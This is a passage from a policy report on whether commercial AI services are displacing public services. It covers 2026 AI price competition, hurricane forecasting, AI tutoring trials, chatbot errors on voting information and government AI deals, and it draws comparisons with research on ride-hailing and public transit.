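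Competition explains only part of the fall in AI prices. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it and fall mostly because technology improves. On this basis, Gundlach and colleagues attributed roughly a threefold fall each year to more efficient methods and a smaller one to better chips. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster than those of open-weight models, and they used the difference to estimate the effect of competition on profit margins. Without rivals, though, sellers could also have kept more of the savings from better technology.

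The price cuts of 2026, which Woolf (2026) lists in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, look more like direct rivalry. In July, OpenAI cut the price of a smaller model, Luna, by 80 percent. According to Woolf, without the cut Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. In September, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the generation after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cost $5 and $30 in June. On the same day, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25.

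When companies react this quickly, a hit-and-run entrant has little time to make money. Competitive pressure in this market therefore seems to come more from existing rivals than from potential ones, and it could weaken if some existing rivals left.

Customers do move between these rivals. Woolf says that trying another model only requires changing one setting in a programming tool. An economist at Ramp, a company that manages business spending, told Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, that a new model can shift billions of dollars of spending between providers within a month. But according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, customers are more attached to their models than the coverage suggests. These claims are not about public bodies, which usually have to do much more than change a setting to switch.

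### Whether the low prices will last

Phillips reported that an index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data fell by 54 percent between late May and October, partly because customers had moved to cheaper models. Critics had expected prices to rise. In April, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that AI companies were selling at a loss and looking to charge more.

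Some of the low prices were nonetheless temporary. Google Cloud listed its Gemini 4 Argon model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November 2026, and at $4 and $20 from December 1. Google says the price of a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is due to double on January 1, 2027. Argon's new price only matches what Anthropic charged for its new Opus model in September, so the increase looks like the end of a discount rather than a company exploiting customers who cannot leave. A public body that had budgeted for the discounted price would still have to cover the increase.

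Subscriptions may be priced further below cost. Morales (2026) reported in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could buy as much as $14,000 of use at OpenAI's list prices. OpenAI loses less than the difference on such a customer, because its list prices include a profit margin.

Baumol's own theory gives a reason to doubt that today's prices can last. In a perfectly contestable market with two or more sellers, the price equals the cost of serving one more customer, which for AI excludes the cost of training. If competition holds prices at that level, companies can keep training new models only while investors or a parent company pay. Without that funding, some sellers will drop out and the rest will charge more. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because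 those models are larger and do more reasoning. A public body that can make do with an older open-weight model avoids most of this problem.

### Rivals in the same data centers

Competing models may also depend on the same infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. An agency that kept Google's Gemini as a backup for Anthropic's Claude might therefore find that both ran in Google's data centers, where one failure could stop both.

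Defenders can answer that five owners are enough to compete on price, and that the companies building the leading models do not control most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. But much of the rest is already used for other purposes. Competition between cloud companies also does little to keep a service running when its host fails, unless the public body has already paid for capacity elsewhere.

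### People who leave a bad service

Defenders of private services also argue on moral grounds that people who leave a bad public service are better off, and that nobody should make them stay for the institution's sake. The Nigerian peanut shippers whom Hirschman described gained when they switched to trucks. Banning the trucks would have kept the railway's angriest customers, but they would have been stuck with poor service for as long as the railway stayed bad. Rich families have always been able to hire a tutor or a lawyer when the public service failed them. If a cheap AI service gives poorer families a similar choice, then protecting the public provider from competition mainly allows its failures to continue.

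Users who stay with a public service may lose when others leave, but their loss can be smaller than the gain to those who leave. In the earlier bus example, a rival took 24 of a route's 240 riders. With a fixed subsidy, service settled at 5.5 buses an hour instead of 6, and the average wait rose from 5 minutes to about 5 minutes and 27 seconds. The 216 riders who stayed waited at most 98 extra minutes in total for each hour of service. If the 24 who left each saved more than about four minutes, riders as a group gained time.

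The result depends on how the city pays for the route. If it pays $1 per rider, service falls to 4.86 buses an hour and the average wait rises by about 70 seconds. Each person who left must then save ten to eleven minutes to make up for the remaining riders' extra waiting. Adding up minutes also ignores who loses them. The remaining riders may have lower incomes and no other way to get to work, and a public service with a duty to serve everyone cannot simply set their losses against other people's gains.

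People can also misjudge the service they are switching to. A rider knows at once whether the car arrived, but someone who takes bad legal advice from a chatbot may not find out until a deadline has passed. Where the government has let a public service deteriorate, as in Starr's "privatization by attrition", the failure is not the fault of the agency that provides it.

### Against government control of AI

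Others argue that government should stay out of the supply of AI altogether. Adam Thierer makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The essay responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in such companies or sharing their profits. Thierer regards both as forms of nationalization. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, because many companies try different things and most fail. If government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

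Thierer argues against government ownership of AI companies, so the essay has less bearing on a city that runs its own tutoring program alongside private ones. That city adds an experiment to the market without stopping anyone else's.

A market also reveals only what customers will pay for. Mozilla's survey describes te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, as having almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of the country has built speech models for it anyway, under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. No ministry planned the project, which supports Thierer's preference for decentralized experiments. But the project met a need that competition between companies had not, and a public body with a duty to serve Māori speakers could not leave such a need to chance.

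### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check, such as whether a private service takes users from a public service or reaches people the public service never served. If most of a tutoring app's students never attended their school's free tutoring hour, the school's program loses little and the public gains a new service. If most of them used to attend, the school may end the program. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using only the app's total number of users. They have to know what those users did before, or compare places where the app arrived early with places where it arrived late.

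Both sides expect costs to fall in the first years after a company takes over a public service, so early savings do not show whether the service has improved. Shleifer argues that private companies will also introduce new and better features, while the worry about incomplete contracts is that the savings will come from cutting whatever the contract did not mention. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring, for example, how a helpline treats unusual callers, and continuing to do so after the first contract comes up for renewal.

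The last fact in dispute is how hard it is for a ministry to change providers. If it can move in a few weeks at little expense, a price increase gives it a reason to leave, and the record of 2026 suggests that it would find willing sellers. If moving takes a year and requires staff the ministry no longer employs, it may never benefit from the fall in market prices.

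## Which public functions AI services are taking over

People and agencies already use commercial AI for a good deal of work that public bodies do. That use alone is not displacement, which would show up as a fall in a public budget, workforce or number of users caused by the private service. Governments also cut services for other reasons. For example, the US National Weather Service lost more than 500 employees to dismissals and early retirement in the first half of 2025, before its hurricane forecasters had used a company's AI model for a full season.

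Few public functions have the records needed for such a test. Robotaxis carry some people who might otherwise have taken a bus, but they have operated in too few cities for too short a time. For weather, schools, official information and office work, there is good evidence of how well AI performs, some evidence of how much people use it, and very little evidence of its effect on public services.

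### Hurricane forecasts

The National Hurricane Center, part of the weather service, predicts the path and strength of storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific and issues the warnings that coastal officials rely on. In 2025 its forecasters began to consult a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Unlike conventional models, which solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, Google's model detects patterns in past weather "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own," as James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public (2025).

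Public bodies supplied most of the data used to train Google DeepMind's model. The company announced in June 2025 that it had trained the model on a reconstruction of past global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, produced the reconstruction, and government forecasting agencies compiled the storm records. Each new forecast also starts from the European Centre's estimate of current conditions. Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the hurricane center and at Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public.

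Each year the center publishes a comparison of its forecasts with what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those of Google's model for the same storms. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, Google | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, Google |
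|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Google's error in predicting storm paths in the Atlantic was 18 percent smaller than that of the official forecasts three days ahead, but 3 percent larger five days ahead, based on only 59 forecasts. The two were about equal at predicting wind strength in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were better at every interval in the eastern Pacific. By September 6, 2026, Google's model was ahead of the official forecasts on storm paths by up to 30 percent at five days and about level with them on strength, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article from the Miami television station Local 10.

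The official forecasters could see Google's forecast before issuing their own, so these figures do not compare people working alone with a machine. They suggest that following the model more closely in 2025 would have improved the forecasters' predictions of storm paths but worsened their predictions of wind strength in the eastern Pacific. The center had reason to be cautious in the first year. It tested the AI tools before relying on them, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, and some did not deliver their results in time for routine use.

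Google supports the center's forecasts through a partnership, so this arrangement is closest to contracting out. The center still decides what to tell the public. It also tries to keep its forecasts steady from one update to the next so that people can rely on them when planning an evacuation. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts changed less between updates than those of several leading models, but their comparison did not include Google's model.

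If Google withdrew its model, the center would use blends of other models. The best of these blends had an average three-day error of 87.4 nautical miles in the Atlantic in 2025, so the center could still forecast, but less accurately. Public bodies are also building AI models. The weather service's parent agency has one, and the European Centre has another that predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecasts in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The European model showed almost no skill at predicting a storm's strength.

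This record complicates Shleifer's argument that public employees have little reason to innovate. The center had already cut its one- to three-day errors by about 75 percent over two decades. Google then improved on the center's accuracy within a year or so, partly by using public data and help from public scientists. A government might respond by no longer funding its own models, but it would still need to fund satellites, weather balloons and research aircraft, because the AI model's forecasts depend on current observations.

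### Climate information

Besides forecasts of particular storms, governments, banks and farmers want to know how flood or drought risk will change over the coming decades. Private firms already do much to adapt this information to its users, and Larosa and colleagues describe three views of how far that should go. One is that climate information is a product, so a firm may restrict access to what it sells. Another is that it is a condition of public safety, so any restriction is a danger. The third is that most of it should be left to the market, although public research bodies tend to produce information before anyone has asked for it. On this view, government should help people learn what they need.

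Their own proposal is to keep core data and early warnings public while firms compete on specialized products. The core data would stay public because they are expensive to produce, any number of people can use them at once, and national security depends on them. Firms can safely compete on products such as a flood assessment for a bank as long as the underlying data stay open. Part of this system already exists. The European Centre runs its own supercomputers and AI chips under agreements between governments, while the leading private climate firms run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

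Google's hurricane model belongs partly to both layers, because a company built it but it helps to produce early warnings. A government that followed the proposal could ask for a copy to run on its own machines, or keep improving a public model until losing Google's would matter little. Large insurers could also blur the line between the layers, because they can afford to build private risk estimates and would then know more about a house's flood risk than its owner does.

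Larosa and colleagues scored the risks and opportunities themselves, as four independent assessors who then agreed on a consensus. Their scores are expert judgment and do not measure what private firms have taken over. Market data would not show this either. One estimate put European revenue from climate services at about €7 billion in 2016 and 2017, while another put global revenue at $5.8 billion in 2024. Unless the market collapsed in between, the two estimates must measure different things.

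### Tutoring and schools

Companies have reached schools mainly through agreements with governments. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that Estonia would offer a version of ChatGPT to secondary school students, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades. In November, Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a pilot of Claude for teachers. In December, Elon Musk's company xAI said that El Salvador would bring the company's chatbot, Grok, to more than a million students over two years. These announcements describe plans, and actual use may differ.

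Three randomized trials reported in 2026 measured students' gains from AI tutors in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial with the largest gain, which involved 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, teachers introduced the topic, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

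Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write the tests, and that firm scaled the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. Because the comparison classes kept their usual lessons, the gain may come partly from the paired work and the new lesson structure. Stronger students also benefited more, with a gain 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student started. A student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below would gain only about 0.06.

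In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two years. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use their existing daily remedial sessions to practice math on Khan Academy, a nonprofit's website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. These students' scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the site's founder, emphasized a higher figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation.

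The students seldom used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering an AI tutor, and may be weak evidence about students who use one regularly.

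The third trial found that AI tutoring lowered students' grades. The University of Maryland had built a study assistant on an OpenAI model, and its provost asked a researcher there to test it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025, with half of the instructors randomly assigned to add the assistant to their course websites. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, compared sections of the same course and found that where students had the assistant, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower and recorded participation on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this result was less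 statistically certain.

The assistant probably did not cause all of this. Bartanen (2026) pointed out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened it. If it harmed only them, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1 percent. Few instructors had turned on its tutoring mode, so it usually just gave the answer. The lower grades may have another cause, such as differences between the two groups of instructors.

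A later and larger trial found that AI helped university students when their own instructors designed it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors built whatever they thought would help, such as practice tutors or simulated clients to interview, and the researchers randomly assigned some classes to start a term later. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the comparison between classes and by 0.32 in the comparison between students. After the trial had begun, the researchers decided to exclude classes whose exams allowed AI, though they had a good reason, since such exams would partly have measured the AI.

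In the two trials with the largest gains, in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers decided how students would use the AI. The trials are therefore a good argument for giving teachers AI but weak evidence for replacing them. Human tutors may be easier to replace. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors preparing people for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains.

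The software's lower price also makes it tempting. Oreopoulos and Low put the Tennessee program's cost at about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A district that replaced a $3,000 tutoring program with the software would save more than 99 percent of the cost but lose about three quarters of the gain, and someone would still have to lead the sessions in which students used it. Not every district wants that trade. An official in one told LA School Report that extra help for struggling students "has to come from a human teacher."

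None of these trials measured whether schools cut staff. Liu and colleagues found that students who used the Maryland assistant were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, one professor reported fewer emails and office-hour visits. These are small shifts from people to software within courses that are still running. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that schools that adopted AI tutors cut their human tutors faster than similar schools that did not. They would also have to account for lost funding, because many American districts had paid for tutoring with federal pandemic aid that expired in 2024.

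### Voting information

Election offices tell people where, when and how to vote. When a voter asks a chatbot instead, it replaces the public service for that voter, though no one decided that it should. In an AP-NORC poll before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The poll did not measure how many asked a chatbot where to vote.

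Chatbots often give wrong answers about voting. NPR reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. Error rates therefore vary widely between chatbots, and voters have no easy way to know which one to trust.

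Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Voters often need several facts, such as the registration deadline, the polling place and which identification to bring. If errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer at the average error rate. But the test did not compare chatbots with people, and election offices also give wrong answers and leave outdated pages online. Asking county offices the same questions by phone would show whether voters get less accurate answers from a chatbot.

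Even an accurate chatbot would not replace the election office, which sets the polling places and has to publish them. The chatbot can only repeat what the office has made available. But if fewer people called or visited election offices, counties could cut the staff who answer questions. The people most likely to be harmed would be those without internet access and those who need help from someone with access to the voter roll.

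### Government offices

Government agencies also contract out work by buying commercial AI for their own staff. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI (which produces text or images) in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Their uses of AI of all kinds nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. These counts show how quickly agencies are trying AI, but a ten-person pilot counts the same as a tool used across a whole agency.

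AI companies have offered their services to federal agencies at very low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for a year for $1 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price, though the government later banned it from federal agencies. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. At $20 a month per employee, an agency with 50,000 employees would have paid $12 million a year.

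In the earlier example of hold-up, a company could discount a contract by the same amount if it expected to earn the money back once the agency found it costly to leave. The companies may have had other motives, such as the publicity of having the government as a customer. The prices agencies pay after the offers end will be better evidence of the companies' motives. OpenAI's offer was due to end in August 2026 and Google's at the end of that year.

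The case for replacing staff with AI tools depends on how much work the tools save. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated its own trial and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on work that no one measures.

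The US government shed hundreds of thousands of employees in 2025, but many had accepted a resignation offer made in January, seven months before the $1 deals, so AI did not cause most of those departures. It could make them harder to reverse if agencies use it instead of rehiring. The Department of Agriculture official who called human review of AI "untenable" was describing an office where the cuts had already happened. In such cases, displacement begins with a political decision about staffing, before the agency adopts a private service.

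### Use and displacement compared

The public provider has shrunk in some of these functions, but there is no good evidence yet that a private AI service caused the decline in any of them.

| Function | What the private AI service does | Main route | Evidence of use | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Predicts storm paths and strength | Contracting out, through a partnership | Strong: official forecasters have consulted it since 2025 | None: staff cuts in early 2025 came before its first season |
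| Climate information | Adapts public data for banks, farmers and cities | Users turn to private firms | Good, but estimates of the market conflict | None shown |
| Tutoring | Explains problems and sets practice | Contracting out; students also use chatbots on their own | Mixed: heavy in Sierra Leone, light in Tennessee and Maryland | Some students ask instructors less; no study of staffing |
| Voting information | Answers questions about how to vote | Users leave | Partial: polls cover candidates and ballot issues | None shown |
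| Government office work | Drafts, summarizes and searches | Contracting out, sometimes after staff cuts | Growing quickly, by official counts | Staff fell, but mostly before the AI deals |

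## What ride-hailing did to public transit

Ride-hailing is the best-documented recent case of an investor-funded private service entering a field that public bodies had long served. Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 and Lyft followed in 2012, both using an app to match passengers with people driving their own cars. Uber reached about 200 American metropolitan areas by the end of 2015, some of them years before others, and transit agencies reported their ridership to the federal government every month throughout. Researchers can use these records to test whether ride-hailing took riders from public transit or brought it more. The evidence on AI tutors and chatbots does not yet allow a similar test.

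Ride-hailing could plausibly either reduce or increase transit ridership. A commuter tired of waiting for the bus can order a car instead. But someone who lives two miles from a train station may start taking the train if a car can get them there. Others may be willing to commute by bus if they know they can get home quickly when a child falls ill. People can also take transit to dinner and a car home when buses run less often.

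### A study that found more riders

Economists often study such questions with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in transit ridership where a company has entered with the change over the same months where it has not yet entered. If ridership in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the company's arrival.

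*Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (Hall, Palsson and Price, 2018) applied this method to monthly ridership from 2004 to 2015, during which Uber operated in 196 metropolitan areas. The comparison would be misleading if Uber had chosen places where transit was already gaining or losing riders. Uber executives said that transit played no part in those choices, and in the data the company mostly entered larger areas before smaller ones. Before Uber entered an area, ridership there had not been diverging from ridership elsewhere.

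Measuring Uber's presence by entry date alone treats its arrival in New York the same as its arrival in Pocatello, Idaho, so Hall and colleagues added a second measure, the share of Google searches in each area that were for "Uber". In the 16 areas where Uber supplied driver numbers, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of drivers per resident. Changes in the two had a correlation of only 0.29.

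Uber's arrival made almost no difference to transit ridership at first, but after two years ridership at the average agency was about 5 percent higher. Agencies in areas with fewer than about 280,000 people lost 5.9 percent of their riders, while those in larger areas gained a statistically uncertain 0.8 percent. Agencies that had few riders before Uber gained 6 percent, and busier ones lost 2.1 percent. Hall and colleagues speculate that a small agency in a big metropolitan area, such as a suburban bus line, runs so few routes that its riders benefit most from using Uber to fill the gaps.

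The 5 percent figure describes the average agency, so a suburban bus line counts as much as the New York subway. When Hall and colleagues weighted each agency by its ridership before Uber, the effect fell to about zero. Uber may have helped many small agencies without noticeably increasing total transit trips.

Hall and colleagues' main estimates also hold constant how much service each agency ran. If an agency lost riders to Uber and then cut its buses, the estimates would leave out the additional riders it lost because of those cuts. Hall and colleagues therefore reran the analysis without those controls, and the average agency still gained riders where people searched for Uber more.

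### Studies that found losses

Other researchers found that ride-hailing took riders from public transit, especially buses. In *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (2019), Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt of the University of Kentucky estimated that bus ridership would fall by 1.7 percent and subway ridership by 1.3 percent for each year after ride-hailing companies entered a city. Streetsblog San Francisco reported in *Study: Uber and Lyft Caused U.S. Transit Decline* (2019) that the analysis covered 22 cities and put San Francisco's total loss of bus ridership since 2010 at 12.7 percent.

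Researchers on a separate project studied San Francisco in more detail, using data collected from the Uber and Lyft apps over six weeks in 2016 to work out where and when people took rides. Between 2010 and 2015 the city ran 11 percent more bus service and gained both residents and jobs, yet bus ridership rose by only 0.3 percent. The researchers estimated that ride-hailing had reduced bus ridership by 9 to 11 percent, with the heaviest losses downtown. They found no clear effect on light rail. *Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of Shanghai that also compares earlier work, lists the San Francisco loss as 10.8 percent.

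A loss of that size is plausible. It comes to 41,000 to 53,000 bus rides a day. Ride-hailing cars carried about 260,000 passengers a day, so former bus riders would make up 16 to 20 percent of them. In an earlier survey of ride-hailing users in the city, 33 percent said they would otherwise have taken transit, which includes trains.

Bus ridership in the United States fell by 15 percent between 2012 and 2018, and rail ridership fell by 3 percent. In *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?*, Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues (2022) examined 215 metropolitan areas over those years and estimated that ride-hailing had cut bus ridership by 10 percent, more than any other cause.

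The National Academies' *Recent Decline in Public Transportation Ridership* (2022) explains how a closely related model, covering 209 areas, produced this result. The model estimates how strongly ridership responds to each factor and multiplies that by how much the factor changed. For example, a 1 percent rise in gas prices raises ridership by 0.14 percent. Gas prices fell 26 to 30 percent between 2012 and 2018, which reduced bus ridership by 3 to 4 percent.

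In the 19 areas that spent the most on transit, buses lost 1.9 percent of their riders for each year since ride-hailing companies arrived. The companies had operated there for an average of 5.7 years by 2018, which compounds to a loss of about 10 percent. In the other areas, buses lost 3.4 percent a year. Rail ridership fell by 2.2 percent a year in middle-sized systems but did not fall measurably in the largest.

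Diao, Kong and Zhao (2021), in *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility*, found the largest losses. Across 174 metropolitan areas, they estimated that the arrival of ride-hailing companies reduced transit ridership by 8.9 percent on average. The loss was 7.7 percent in the first year and levelled off at about 16 percent from the third year. The arrival of a second company reduced ridership by about another 2 percent.

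| Study | Places and period | Measure of ride-hailing | Effect on transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 196 areas with Uber, 2004–2015 | Entry date; Google searches | Average agency up 5% after two years; about zero when weighted by ridership |
| Graehler and colleagues | 22 US cities | Years since entry | Bus down 1.7% a year, subway down 1.3% a year |
| Erhardt and colleagues | 215 areas, 2012–2018 | Years since entry | Bus down 10%; rail down 10% in mid-sized areas, little changed in the largest |
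| Diao and colleagues | 174 areas that the companies had entered by 2016 | Entry date; years since entry | All transit down 8.9% on average, about 16% from the third year |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted transit agencies. Diao and colleagues used similar data and methods to Hall and colleagues, but added up all the agencies in each metropolitan area. They argue that small agencies can dominate an average that treats every agency alike. Their argument fits Hall and colleagues' finding that the gain disappears when large agencies are given more weight, but it does not explain why one team found no change overall and the other a large loss.

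The period studied also matters, because Hall and colleagues' study period ended in 2015, when ride-hailing was still small in most places. In New York, passengers took about 163,000 ride-hailing trips a day in October 2015 and 680,000 in October 2018. The national decline in bus ridership was steepest between 2014 and 2018. A private service that helped transit when people used it as an occasional backup could hurt transit once they used it every day.

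But Diao and colleagues studied companies' arrivals only up to 2016, so the period cannot explain the large losses they found. The treatment of trends may explain them. Hall and colleagues let each metropolitan area follow its own straight-line trend to avoid blaming Uber for a decline already under way, but such a trend can also hide part of an effect that builds up slowly. Diao and colleagues did not include these trends, and they found that the companies preferred areas with more transit riders and less congestion. Their estimated loss of 7.7 percent within a year of a company's arrival is more than twice the yearly loss in any of the other studies, and some of it probably had other causes.

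Counting the years since ride-hailing arrived has a similar weakness. The count rises every year whether or not people use the service, so its estimated effect can include anything else that was steadily drawing riders away. Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant, notes that car ownership rose in many American cities in the late 2010s, partly because loans were cheap. The National Academies' model accounts for the share of households without a car, but not for every such change. The research team also tested more than 100 versions of the model before choosing one, which makes the exact numbers less certain than their statistical significance suggests.

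The results for small cities are especially doubtful. Most American ride-hailing trips took place in nine large metropolitan areas, but the model estimates that ride-hailing reduced bus ridership by about the same total amount, roughly 10 percent, in small areas as in large ones. The National Academies report suggests two possible reasons: transit may be more resilient in dense cities, and the companies may have grown faster in the markets they entered later. It would still be surprising if small-city buses had lost as large a share of their riders in three years as San Francisco's had in five.

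Some findings hold up across methods. Buses lost about a tenth of their riders in San Francisco, where researchers had the best data on actual rides. Rail in the largest cities lost much less than buses, and perhaps nothing, although Graehler and colleagues found otherwise for subways. Hall and colleagues, who were the most favorable to Uber, agreed with the National Academies that transit fared worse in smaller areas than in larger ones. The national 10 percent figure for buses is possible but may well be too high. *What's eating public transit in the United States?* (2022), another study of the same decade, reports that researchers have not agreed on the main cause of the decline.

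The effect can also change as a market matures. Jin and colleagues examined almost 17 million ride-hailing trips taken in Shanghai in September 2022, when the market was close to saturation. About 9 percent of the trips fed transit by beginning or ending at a station. Another 9 percent could have been made by transit at a reasonable speed and price, though this share ranged from 5 to 22 percent depending on how they defined "reasonable". Earlier work using 2016 data put Shanghai's replaceable share at 15 to 38 percent. In Chicago in 2019 and 2020, about 2 percent of trips fed transit and 47 percent were replaceable.

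These are shares of trips that transit could have carried, and some of the passengers would otherwise have driven or stayed home. Shanghai's transit system carries nearly four times as many daily trips as ride-hailing does, so ride-hailing there can take passengers to more stations and faces stronger competition from transit than in most American cities.

### Riders left, but the buses kept running

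On average, American transit agencies added service between 2012 and 2018 even as riders left. The frequency loop would have led them to cut it. According to the National Academies, agencies ran 4 percent more bus miles in the areas that spent the most on transit, 12 percent more in the middle group and 9 percent more in the lowest, while ridership fell by 14 to 16 percent in all three groups.

Agencies could do this because taxes pay for much of American transit. But buses carried 18 to 25 percent fewer riders per mile, so the public paid more per trip. In the areas that spent the least, average fares also rose 18 percent after inflation, which the National Academies report associates with a 4 percent loss of riders. Ride-hailing took riders from public transit in these years but did not displace it, since the public provider did not shrink.

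### Towns that chose a private service

Some places went further and paid a ride-hailing company to carry their residents. Hall and colleagues mention Tampa, Florida; Dublin, California; and Philadelphia, which worked with Uber in 2016 and 2017 to supplement or replace weak transit service.

Innisfil, a town of about 37,000 people north of Toronto, had no buses of its own. In 2017 it estimated that one bus would cost C$270,000 a year and two would cost C$610,000, and decided to subsidize Uber rides instead. Residents paid a flat fare of C$3 to C$5 to places such as the recreation center and the commuter train station, and the town paid the rest. It also took C$5 off other rides. People who could not drive gained a door-to-door service across a large, sparsely populated area that two buses could not have covered.

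The service's popularity made it expensive for the town, which paid roughly C$640,000 in 2018, or about C$7 a ride. In April 2019 the town raised the flat fares by C$1, cut the discount on other rides to C$4 and limited each resident to 30 subsidized rides a month.

A bus costs about the same to run whether it carries five people or thirty, so each additional rider lowers the cost per trip, but a town that subsidizes car rides pays about the same for each one. At C$7 a ride, the Uber program costs less than two buses up to about 87,000 rides a year and more after that. As ridership grows, a town that pays by the ride eventually has to discourage trips that a transit agency would welcome.

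Innisfil could end the arrangement fairly easily. It had not sold any buses or laid off any drivers, so starting a bus service would be about as hard as it was in 2017. Losing the service would be harder for residents who had given up a car or taken a job because of it. Because riders paid a flat fare, the town paid the difference if Uber charged more for a trip.

In September 2020, Wilson, North Carolina, a city of about 50,000, ended its fixed bus routes and hired Via, a company that runs on-demand vans. Passengers book a ride by app or phone, walk to a nearby corner and share the van with others going the same way. The fare started at $1.50 and later rose to $2.50. Neighborhoods far from the old routes gained service, and people no longer had to plan their day around an hourly bus.

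A shared van also costs more per passenger than a busy bus. For example, a van that costs $45 an hour and carries four passengers an hour costs about $11 a trip. The number of vans limits rides even without a formal cap. When demand grows and the budget does not, people wait longer or cannot book a ride at all.

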